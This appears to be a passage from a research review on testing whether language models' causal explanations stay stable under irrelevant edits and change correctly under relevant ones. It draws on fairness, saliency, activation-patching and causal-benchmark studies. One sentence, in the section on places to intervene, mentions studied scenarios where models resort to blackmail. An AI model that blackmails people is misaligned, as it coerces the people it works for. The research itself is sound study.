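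This is a serious restriction for reviews and job applications, where sentiment or gender may affect almost everything in the text. It matters much less for a story written for a test. If the tester changes only the gardener's coat, all the other sentences are unaffected, so a predictor can use them freely. The tester can also run the model on both versions of each story and compare the results, without relying on independence.

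But averaging over stories can hide changes in the model's answers. If a model blames the frost in 40% of the stories with a green coat and 40% of those with a brown one, it may still have changed its answer in many of the pairs. The tester has to compare the two versions of each story before calculating any totals.

### The link to fairness

Researchers had already used nearly the same condition to define fair treatment. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the group, X for the person's other recorded attributes and Ŷ(a) for the prediction with the group set to a. The condition is

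P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The terms after the bar describe the person as they actually are, on both sides of the equation. When the prediction is a fixed function of X, Fawkes and Evans show that this is equivalent to the definition from Veitch and colleagues, with the group as Z.

In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a company sets car insurance premiums. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to choose red cars. People of a certain race also tend to choose red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the company charges more for red cars, a customer of that race may pay more than they would have paid had they been of another race and bought a blue car. Leaving race out of the pricing formula does not prevent this. In a simple linear version of the example, including race makes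 the formula fair, because it can then subtract the effect of race on car colour and estimate aggression alone.

The example shows that the choice of counterfactual determines what the test measures. Changing the word for a customer's race while leaving the red car in the application shows whether that word affects the premium, but not what the premium would have been if the customer had always been of another race. The earlier edit to the nursing candidates, which swapped only their genders, was also of this narrower type.

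The two independences have names in fairness research. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group, and equalised odds requires the same among people with the same true outcome. Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could be the basic notion, with the causal structure determining which of these statistical conditions to enforce.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, warns against treating the two notions as interchangeable. Silva, a co-author of the original counterfactual fairness paper, gives an example that amounts to scoring each applicant by how far they are above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds. Whether an applicant would have had the same score in the other group depends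 on how closely their actual result matches the one they would have had there. Nobody can measure this, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. A claim of counterfactual fairness therefore rests partly on causal assumptions that no data can confirm.

### From labels to the content of an explanation

Two labels are either the same or different, but two explanations can have no sentence in common and still give the same causes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore introduce a map H from a response to its content, which for them includes its recommendations, assumptions and tone. A language model may also respond differently each time it runs, so they compare probabilities. For two prompts x and x′ that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and for every possible content h, they require

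P(H(response) = h | x) ≈ P(H(response) = h | x′)

The comparison is between two versions of the same prompt, so changes in different prompts cannot cancel out as they did with the shoes and hats.

Tests that compare only labels can miss failures that appear in free text. Demir and colleagues trained one model to assign similar probabilities to each next word whether a prompt described, for example, a man or a woman. The model did well on tests with a fixed set of answers but much worse when it wrote freely, because it inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar responses.

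They also concede that H "has no general form". *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It requires a model's answer and reasoning to be equivalent in meaning after a rewording, so it also needs a definition of equivalence, for which it uses a numerical measure of textual similarity. For causal explanations, the choice of H is narrower because H only has to keep the causal claims.

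A simple version of H lists the causes an explanation cites. Both of these explanations of the greenhouse deaths would produce the list "fuse, heater, frost":

- The fuse blew and stopped the heater, so the frost killed the plants.
- The frost blew the fuse, which stopped the heater, and the plants died without heat.

The second explanation wrongly makes the frost a cause of the blown fuse. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, would show the difference. The two-part test requires the same causes in the same roles, so H should produce a graph unless the roles are obvious from the question.

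H should also record superfluous causes. Under the definition in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), "Suzy threw and Billy threw" does not explain why a bottle shattered, because it includes more than is needed. A marker who checked only for Suzy's throw would treat it as equivalent to the correct explanation.

### Explanations that should change in step

Suppose a story says that Ali, the gardener, switched off the heater, and a tester renames him Brown throughout. An explanation that still blames Ali is unchanged but now wrong. It should give the gardener the same causal role but call him Brown. Mathematicians call this property equivariance: the output changes to match the change in the input.

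Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, apply the distinction to explanations of neural networks. Let g be a change to an input x, such as shifting a recording of a heartbeat along in time, and let e(x) be the explanation of the network's output. The two conditions are

invariance: e(gx) = e(x)

equivariance: e(gx) = g′e(x)

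where g′ is the corresponding change to the explanation. Suppose the network detects an abnormal heartbeat equally well before and after the shift. If the explanation lists the training examples that most influenced the result, the list should stay the same. If it highlights the most important stretch of the recording, the highlight should move with the recording. To score an explanation method, Crabbé and van der Schaar average the similarity between the two sides of the relevant equation over many such changes, with 1 as a perfect score.

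They found that several popular methods scored below 1 even when the network itself was perfectly invariant. When the network was only nearly invariant, the highlighting methods often scored much worse, so a small loss of invariance in the network can accompany a large loss in the explanation. They also proved that averaging an explanation over all the changes always produces an invariant one. Averaging can therefore give a perfect invariance score even if the original explanation was wrong.

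When a test renames people or places, the tester can restore the original names in the new explanation before comparing it with the old one. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide when a language model should decline to answer. The method replaces the names in a question and its supporting documents with invented ones, asks the question again, and restores the original names in the answer. If the result often differs from the first answer, the model was probably relying on what it remembered about the real names, so the model declines to answer.

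On FaithEval, a set of questions with inadequate or misleading evidence, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 70% of the time with the renaming method, compared with 5% when the researchers simply asked it the questions. A method that judges whether the evidence is sufficient reached 71%, but it also declined half of the questions in another collection, MIRAGE, where the renaming method declined 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model that answers from memory can pass a test that only requires the same answer after the names change.

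Exact equivariance can be too strict when a question has several right answers. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, asked GPT-5.2 for values that make a logical formula true. For "*a* or *b*", making either letter true is enough. If the model makes *a* true both before and after someone swaps the letters, undoing the swap changes the second answer to *b* true, which is different but still correct. GPT-5.2 was right 99.73% of the time. For formulas with five letters, it scored 1.03% on a scale where 100% means that its answers always matched once the renaming was undone. Işık and Li also built a small specialist model whose design guarantees 100% on this scale, and it was right 98.03% of the time.

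The same thing can happen with "Why did the plants die?", since the explanation may emphasise the fuse in one run and the frost in another. The tester can specify the contrast in the question, as in the previous section, or run each version many times and compare how often each explanation appears.

Putting these pieces together gives a condition for event explanations. Let E(s) be the model's explanation of a story s, and let g be an edit that makes no causal difference. For every possible content h,

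P(H(E(gs)) = g′h) ≈ P(H(E(s)) = h)

When the edit changes the coat, g′ leaves the causal graph unchanged, so the condition is plain invariance. When the edit renames the gardener, g′ also renames him in the causal graph. The story's causal rules determine g′, regardless of what the model does.

When a model explains its own answer, the process by which it reached that answer takes the place of the story. The condition applies only if the edit does not change that process. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) therefore requires the model's "functional state" to stay fixed while the wording around it changes. The gender swap in the nursing example fails this requirement because it changed which candidate GPT-3.5 preferred.

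## Why stability is not enough without selective interventions

A program could satisfy the invariance condition for event explanations without reading the story. Suppose it always prints "The fuse blew and stopped the heater, so the frost killed the plants." Its explanation stays the same when a tester renames the gardener or tapes over the alarm light, as it should, but it also stays the same when the night is mild and the plants are healthy. Stability is evidence of causal reasoning only if the explanation also changes correctly when a real cause changes.

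### Explanations that stay the same when they should change

Researchers had already run into this problem with image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network. They randomized the weights of trained networks (the numbers set during training), layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change substantially. Maps from two widely used methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed, while Gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

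The unchanged maps had looked convincing because they picked out the shapes in the picture. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any information about the network, produced very similar images. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise arbitrary answers. The Guided BackProp map of a handwritten zero changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted it as a sensible explanation.

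Language models can make a similar mistake with familiar puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize, and the contestant does better by switching. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the problem so that the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles and found that they confidently repeated memorised solutions or reasons that no longer fitted the puzzle.

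The extent of the problem varies between models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have no trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes, where they looked for an inventive answer about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned plainly on most of the lookalikes, while each of the other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

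### Explanations that change for no good reason

Requiring only that explanations change doesn't work either, because an explainer that picks them at random will change them constantly. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that random noise does extremely well on the saliency test. The test gives higher scores to maps that look different after the weights change, and two independent patterns of noise have nothing in common. It therefore favours noisy methods over informative ones. Guided BackProp had failed the test, but it was better than the plain gradient method at finding the image regions that most affected the network's output when blurred.

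They also questioned how much a faithful map should change. In some networks, part of the signal skips over each layer, so randomising one layer may change the output little, and a faithful map should then change little too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result also depends on the task. Guided BackProp passed the test when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label.

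Nobody knows what the correct map for a randomised network looks like, so the test can only measure whether the map changed. To check whether it changed correctly, a tester needs an edit whose consequences are known in advance.

### What makes an intervention selective

A selective intervention alters one chosen cause and nothing else except what follows from it. Woodward's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, make this precise. Suppose an electrician connects a backup supply to find out whether the heater affects the plants. The conditions are:

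- The intervention alone sets the target. The heater runs because of the backup, whatever the fuse does.
- It reaches the outcome only through the target. The electrician does not also wrap the plants in fleece.
- Nothing that affects the outcome by another route brings the intervention about. The electrician does not wait for a mild night, when the plants would live anyway.
- It leaves the outcome's other causes as they were. The frost is as hard as before.

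The third condition is easy to overlook. In one version of the barometer example, an experimenter sets the dial by hand to match the air pressure, so the reading still correlates with storms. A set of test stories would have the same fault if the writer added backups only to stories about hardy plants.

Woodward defines an intervention in relation to a particular outcome, so an edit can be selective for one outcome but not for another. If the electrician leaves the door open while replacing the fuse, the cold air that gets in spoils the experiment on the plants, but not one on the alarm light, which cold air does not affect.

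The writer of an invented story can meet all four conditions by deciding what happens in it, but the wording is harder to control. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied how much a text's sentiment affects the scores given by reward models, which score the responses of other language models. A language model rewrote each text with the opposite sentiment, under instructions to change nothing else. The model nearly always corrected typos as well, and sometimes changed the length or tone. When it reversed the sentiment again, the scores did not return to their original values.

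To correct for this, they compare the first rewrite with the second, since both have had their typos corrected. They prove that this gives the right average effect if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whatever the sentiment. Some features are too closely connected for this to work. *GENIE* (2026), which introduces a measure of how novel a text's content is, found that edits to plot, social atmosphere or perspective also disturbed other features. It may be impossible to change a text's plot without changing anything else.

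Even a one-word edit can affect a language model in two ways. Changing "frosty" to "mild" removes the frost from the story, but it also removes a word that often appears near dead plants in the training data. Either change could lead the model to the right new explanation. Saying instead that the temperature never fell below 8°C would change the same fact but give the model fewer word associations to rely on.

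### Three places to intervene

A tester can change the facts of a described scenario, a feature of the prompt that may influence the model's answer, or the model's internal activations, and each change tests a different claim.

Changing the facts of a scenario tests whether explanations of events follow its causal rules. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) gave models scenarios such as one where A causes B, B causes C, and someone has intervened to set B. They asked whether A could still change C. It can't, because the intervention cuts the link from A to B. The stated rules determine the right answer, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it.

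Changing a feature of the prompt tests whether a self-explanation mentions something that influenced the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a question about why Jordan did something, with the options "to be helpful" and "to take credit". If adding the word "secretly" switches the model's answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An explanation that still describes Jordan as a generous colleague leaves out what changed the answer. Counting mentions isn't enough, though, because an explanation that copied the whole prompt would always include the word.

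The word "secretly" also changes the facts about Jordan, so the tester could use the same edit to check the event explanation. The tester would then ask whether secrecy is evidence of that motive, rather than whether the word affected the model's answer.

Neither edit shows what happens inside the model. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that if a planted cue changes the answer and the explanation omits it, the model may have ignored the cue while writing the explanation, or used it without naming it. To investigate, researchers alter activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In activation patching, they copy some activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes.

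*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used patching to test whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, relied on the reasoning it wrote down. Each puzzle was a chain of two to six lookups among invented facts, and the model wrote out every step. The researchers changed one fact so that a step would give a different result, ran the model again, and copied the activations from that step into the original run. If the model was using the step, a specific final answer should follow. That answer appeared 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activations into a random position.

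When the researchers edited the written step instead, the predicted answer appeared 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its written reasoning, although an edit also leaves altered text for the model to reread, which patching does not. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that text edits can also understate this reliance. In scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences that researchers inserted into the reasoning had little effect because the models often ignored or overwrote them. Replacement sentences that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. A lookup puzzle gives a model little reason to reject an edited step, which may explain the difference.

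Internal interventions can also fail to be selective. *What Would Falsify It?* identified a pattern in one model's activations that represented which option a cue had named. Altering the activations along this pattern shifted the model's next-word probabilities during its explanation. But a pattern fitted to scrambled cue labels, which contained no information about the real cue, produced an effect 61% to 76% as large. Most of the original effect was therefore not evidence that the explanation drew on the cue, though the explanation might still have done so in some other way.

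*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Methods for studying neural networks, including causal methods, have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison. It also notes that when researchers disable one part of a network, another may take over, like the greenhouse's backup heater. The answer then stays the same, even though the disabled part had been producing it.

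### Scoring both parts of the test

A simple score for event explanations combines two numbers. Let S be the share of irrelevant edits that leave the content of the explanation unchanged, and C the share of relevant edits that produce the correct change. To count towards C, the explanation must be right both before and after the edit. The score is

S + C − 1

Two of the four edits to the greenhouse story are irrelevant (the renaming and the taped light), and two are relevant (the mild night and the backup supply). Suppose there are only three possible explanations: the plants died because the fuse stopped the heater in a frost, they lived because there was no frost, or they lived because the heater kept running. The table gives scores for five imaginary explainers. Its third column shows how often a relevant edit changes the explanation, whether or not the new one is correct.

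| Explainer | S | Any change | C | S + C − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the fuse, heater and frost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the three explanations at random | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | −5/9 |
| Follows the light: deaths if it is on, heater running if it is off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Follows the outcome: fuse, heater and frost if the plants died, heater running if they lived | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
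| Follows the causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The random explainer repeats itself one time in three, and is right both before and after a relevant edit one time in nine. The explainer that follows the light gets the taped-light and mild-night cases wrong, as did the earlier reader who relied only on association.

C must require the correct change. If any change counted, the explainer that follows the outcome would score 1, the same as the explainer that follows the causes. Yet its explanation for the mild night is that the heater saved the plants, when the heater was off. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made the same distinction by counting a patch as a success only if it produced the predicted answer. In up to 19% of cases, the answer changed to something else.

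The explanation must also be right before the edit. A program that always output "the heater kept running" would be right about the backup story whatever its input. Kasetty and colleagues dealt with a similar case, in which A affects C both before and after an intervention. A model that wrongly answers "no" both times correctly implies that the relation did not change. They gave no credit for this unless the model had also answered correctly about the original system.

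The formula has the same form as Youden's J, a statistic for medical tests. J is the share of sick patients that a test detects plus the share of healthy patients that it clears, minus 1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J suits choosing programs that judge the output of language models, because it does not depend on how common each type of case is. They recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks the judges in the same order. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. One judge detected 76% of these and another detected 57%, but the second had higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it made fewer mistakes on the many harmless responses. The first judge had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

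The same problem would arise in a test with nine irrelevant edits for every relevant one. The explainer that never changes would be right 90% of the time, but S + C − 1 would still be 0. Another safeguard is to use equal numbers of each type, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did when it trained models to predict whether patching would change their output. A model that always predicted "no change" would then be right only half the time.

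Random guessing normally gives a J of 0, but the random explainer in the table scores below 0 because each relevant edit has one right explanation and two wrong ones. The explainer that never changes and the one that follows the light both score 0 for different reasons, so a tester should report S and C as well as J.

### Why easy items mislead

Separating S from C does not help if most of the edits are easy. Suppose a tester uses ten irrelevant edits (nine renamings and one taped light) and ten relevant edits (nine backups and one mild night). The explainer that follows the light then has S = 0.9 and C = 0.9, for a score of 0.8, although the same explainer scored 0 in the table. Its score is higher because the light and the causes lead to the same explanation on most of these edits.

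Kasetty and colleagues found such a shortcut in their own questions. When an intervention does not affect the relationship being asked about, a model can answer correctly by repeating the description of that relationship and ignoring the intervention. In the lookup puzzles, the results of text edits and activation patching also differed most on the easiest items. Text edits gave a result 20.2 percentage points higher on two-step puzzles, but only 6.6 points higher on six-step ones. Text edits would therefore have exaggerated the model's reliance on its written steps more in a test of mostly short puzzles than in a test of long ones.

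A tester can guard against this by first listing the likely shortcuts, then writing edits for which relying on a shortcut gives a different explanation than relying on the causes. The taped light and the mild night both test for an explainer that relies on the light, and the mild night also tests for one that relies on the outcome. Reporting results separately for each type of edit keeps nine successful renamings from hiding a failure on the taped light.

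## Testing explanations of events when the causal structure is known

Writing edits that test a language model's reasoning is slow by hand, and a few stories about one scenario can't show much about the model, so researchers usually have a program write the stories. The program turns a causal model into a short description and a question, then calculates the right answer from the causal model's rules. The tester then knows in advance which edits should leave the answer unchanged, such as renaming a variable, and which may change it, such as altering a rule.

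### How CLadder produces its questions

The most common source of such questions is CLadder, a program Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 20 other evaluations that have used its data. CLadder picks a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question, then turns them into a question in English. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels (seeing, doing and imagining), and every answer is yes or no. Some versions use nonsense words for the variables, and others contradict common sense.

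*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) includes a CLadder question about whether taking all assigned drugs will increase a patient's chance of having freckles. Among patients whose doctors did not assign them a drug treatment, 30% have freckles and 18% take all their assigned drugs. Among patients whose doctors did assign one, 29% have freckles and 59% take all their assigned drugs.

Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers freckles by one. If assignment shares no causes with freckles and affects them only through the drugs, the effect of taking the drugs is

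(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no. But a reader who finds it implausible that drugs cause freckles will also answer no, without doing any arithmetic.

### Replacing the names with placeholders

To tell these two readers apart, Yu and Zhou replaced the names of the variables with symbols such as X₁ and X₂ and left the causal graph and the probabilities as they were. This is a reformulation, so a language model that works from the graph and the numbers should give the same answer. They tested 14 models, five small ones with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and nine with 70 billion or more. The small models answered 1,500 questions, 500 from each level, with these average accuracies:

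| Level | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention (doing) | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | 56.0% | 53.4% |

On interventional questions, accuracy fell for all five small models, by 7.6 points on average. The nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average, from 64.2% to 57.5%, although one of them, Hermes-3-405B, improved slightly. Guessing scores about 50%, so the small models lost nearly two-thirds of their margin over guessing, and the larger ones lost almost half.

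The models were already guessing on observational questions, so placeholders could not lower their accuracy there. The absence of a drop therefore does not support Yu and Zhou's claim that placeholders do not simply make every question harder. A second check, in which the researchers put placeholders into CLadder questions that already used nonsense words, has the same problem. The average drop on interventional questions was close to zero, but two of the five models gave almost the same answer every time, and the other three scored near chance. This check does show that nonsense words lowered the models' accuracy about as much as placeholders did, even though nonsense words leave the grammar intact.

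The differences between stories are better evidence, and they follow the pattern that memorised beliefs would produce. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, where people have firm beliefs about causes, but rose by 8.8 on questions about water.

The way Yu and Zhou collected answers limits what we can conclude about newer models. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word, or told the model to output only the answer. Few people could do the freckles calculation without intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Worked examples also helped one of the small models, Qwen2.5-14B. After seeing five, it answered 72.2% of the placeholder questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the original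 questions without examples. The study tested no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Some of the replacements also damaged the questions. In one question, people who "drink coffee" are more likely to hear an alarm, and the last sentence is about whether "X₂ coffee" increases the chance of it. The program had replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so a reader has to guess that X₂ means drinking. In the printed version of the freckles question, freckles are X₃ in the data but X₂ in the final sentence. If the models were given this version, they were answering a different question from the intended one.

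Accuracy fell much more on two other collections, CRASS and e-CARE, which test everyday causal knowledge. The nine larger models dropped from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. These collections do not come with causal models, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. If a question says that a woman dropped a vase and asks what would have happened if she had dropped a cushion, the edited version says that an X₁ dropped an X₂ and asks what would have happened if it had dropped an X₃. Nobody could tell from this whether anything would have broken. Replacing the names in a CLadder question is an irrelevant edit when the program does it cleanly, because the question is meant to contain everything needed to answer it. Replacing the nouns in an everyday question removes relevant information, so a drop in accuracy should be expected.

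### Shortcuts in the generated questions

Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions to investigate what such scores mean, and found that many answers follow from superficial patterns. Questions about average effects often give the chance of the outcome without the supposed cause, then the chance with it, and ask whether the cause makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the coffee question they are 42% and 66%, so a reader can answer yes without using the rest of the question.

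That comparison is sound when nothing else affects both the cause and the outcome. It fails in cases like that of the drug that appeared to save lives because doctors gave it to resistant patients. CLadder's questions too rarely distinguish these two situations.

A random forest, a simple statistical program that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using only surface features of the text. Four small language models also learned the patterns quickly, going from scores between 52% and 64% to above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions with answers. Copies of CLadder have been on the internet since 2023, so newer models may have learned the patterns in the same way, but Clarke and colleagues could not inspect the training data to confirm this.

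Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Removing the background and the description of the causal graph lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the probabilities lowered them more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

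The deletions support the narrower conclusion that CLadder questions can often be answered without such reasoning. When the description of the graph is deleted, a model can often reconstruct the graph from the variable names, because it is common knowledge that smoking leaves tar in the lungs and that tar harms them. A model may also guess well without the numbers but still use them when they are given. The correct response to a question with missing information is that the answer cannot be determined, but the yes-or-no format does not allow that response.

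GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong once "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different names, it was right only 8% of the time even before the word was removed. The leading models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar collection with abstract names, but the random forest scored 79.1% despite being trained only on CLadder. CounterBench must have surface patterns of its own, so it is not a clean measure of reasoning either.

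Newer models do better on at least one other causal test. In one table of *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% and GPT-5.5 had 81.0%.

### The same material with a different causal question

To keep models from relying on surface patterns, *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that look alike but have opposite answers. Each pair is built from a set of three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon. The answer to "Do higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, while the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both?" is yes. To stop a model from learning that the second form of question always gets a yes, *CausalFlip* also uses sets for which the answers are reversed, such as typing practice, typing speed and the week of the city budget.

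A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on one question from each pair and tested on the other. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would get every test question wrong. The test questions covered three causal structures: a common cause, a chain, and two causes of one effect.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Two causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
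| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with reasoning steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps, gradually withdrawn | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

In the last row, the researchers always trained the model on the answer but gradually stopped training it on the reasoning steps, starting with the earliest. Training on reasoning steps helped a great deal, while training on answers alone barely helped. But each step was a stock sentence about causal paths that led directly to the answer, so the model may have learned to recognise three structures and repeat the sentence for each.

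The researchers also inserted a fixed passage of irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points with ordinary reasoning steps and by 9.2 when the steps were gradually withdrawn. The drop shows that irrelevant text interfered with what the model learned. A trained model might respond differently if a tester added an irrelevant sentence to the story in a new question.

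Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, keep the wording of the evidence fixed and change the question it is meant to address. Suppose researchers compare schools that joined a programme with schools that did not, to see whether the programme improved results. Evidence that both groups' sixth-grade maths scores had been moving in parallel beforehand makes the comparison more convincing for sixth-grade maths. It does not address ninth-grade maths, so the right label for that question is "wrong target". A reader who reacts only to the evidence's favourable tone will get one of the two questions wrong.

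Kong and Li wrote 49 such pairs, and two independent reviewers agreed on the label for 95 of the 98 questions. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without asking the models to write an answer. The classifier got both questions right in 18 to 21 of the pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B it got 21, but the answer option the model scored highest was right for both questions in only four. The model's activations therefore held information about the target that its preferred answers mostly did not reflect. The study leaves open whether larger reasoning models confuse targets in this way.

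### Changing a premise and changing it back

Both of those methods require someone to know the right answers. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't, called double counterfactual consistency. The language model answers a question, changes one of its premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match. In the greenhouse example, the model would explain the deaths, suppose the backup supply was connected and explain the survival, then suppose it was disconnected and explain the deaths again.

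The researchers tried this with six small models on school maths problems, competition maths and short computer programs. On the school problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised solutions. On the programs, consistency was usually higher than accuracy. When models failed, it was often because they had reversed a change incorrectly. Phi-4, for example, gave mismatched answers because its third question did not restore the original one.

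The check also works as a filter. If the answers disagree, the model tries again until they agree, which took an average of 3.97 attempts. Filtering improved most models' results on altered school problems, whether the alteration added a distracting detail or a new condition that affected the answer. The Qwen models did worse on problems with distracting details because the method's worked examples hurt them more than the filter helped. They improved once the researchers removed the examples.

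The check ignores the middle answer, so the program that always blames the fuse, the heater and the frost would pass every time. Lin and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they used consistency as a training reward. With too much training, a model could learn that the last answer should repeat the first. When the causal model is known, the tester can grade the middle answer too. The third answer then shows whether the language model has stopped applying a change that no longer holds.

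### The order of telling

A story can mention an effect before its cause without changing what caused what. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, used this to test whether language models infer causes from sentence order. They started with chains of 4 to 20 events and had a language model write each chain as a story, either from first cause to last effect or backwards. In one backward story, a charity fundraiser took place because of a wine tasting, which someone had organised because of an art exhibition. Three graduate students who had not seen the chains recovered the right order from over 98% of 150 sampled stories, so the backward versions were clear enough for people.

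The models, mainly GPT-4o, did very well on forward stories and much worse on backward ones, often treating the event mentioned first as the cause. Longer stories made this worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help much. Asking the model to list all the causal links in the story, then having a program read the answer off the list, did help. On backward stories this method did about 50% better than asking the model directly, and as well as it did on forward stories. The improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model its own list along with the story and asked again.

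A second experiment used stories that conflict with what a model learned in training. Yamin and colleagues took causal links from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web, and separated the pairs of events that the model classified as a normal cause and effect from those it classified as strange, such as riverbank erosion leading to higher prices. All of these stories described causes before their effects.

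| Stories | Causes and effects | Asked directly | Step by step | Read from listed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | Expected | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a language model | Surprising | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | Expected | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | Surprising | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current reasoning model may well do better when asked directly. The gap between the columns still matters for testing any model's explanations, because it shows that a model can list the links of a story correctly yet contradict them when asked about two of the events. GPT-4o would have seemed almost perfect to a tester who collected only the lists, and unable to follow the story to one who collected only the answers.

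### From answers to explanations

Most of these studies score yes-or-no answers, but a few come closer to scoring explanations. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* asks for "the cause(s)" of an event in a system whose rules the prompt lists in full, so a model cannot get the answer right by guessing between two options. Its 25 diagrams include cases of preemption, where a correct answer must leave out the idle backup cause. The answer key is less secure, since the researchers developed their definition of a cause during the study, partly by testing it on variations of the diagrams.

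In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) score each stage of an answer separately against a reference causal graph. The stages are the variables, the links between them, the change in the premise, and the new outcome. On CRASS, GPT-5 scored 92.3 out of 100 for identifying the factor that changes and 91.7 for the outcome, but 87.4 for the variables between them. The scores penalise both missing and extra items. In the greenhouse example, the heater comes between the fuse and the plants, and an explanation can easily skip it.

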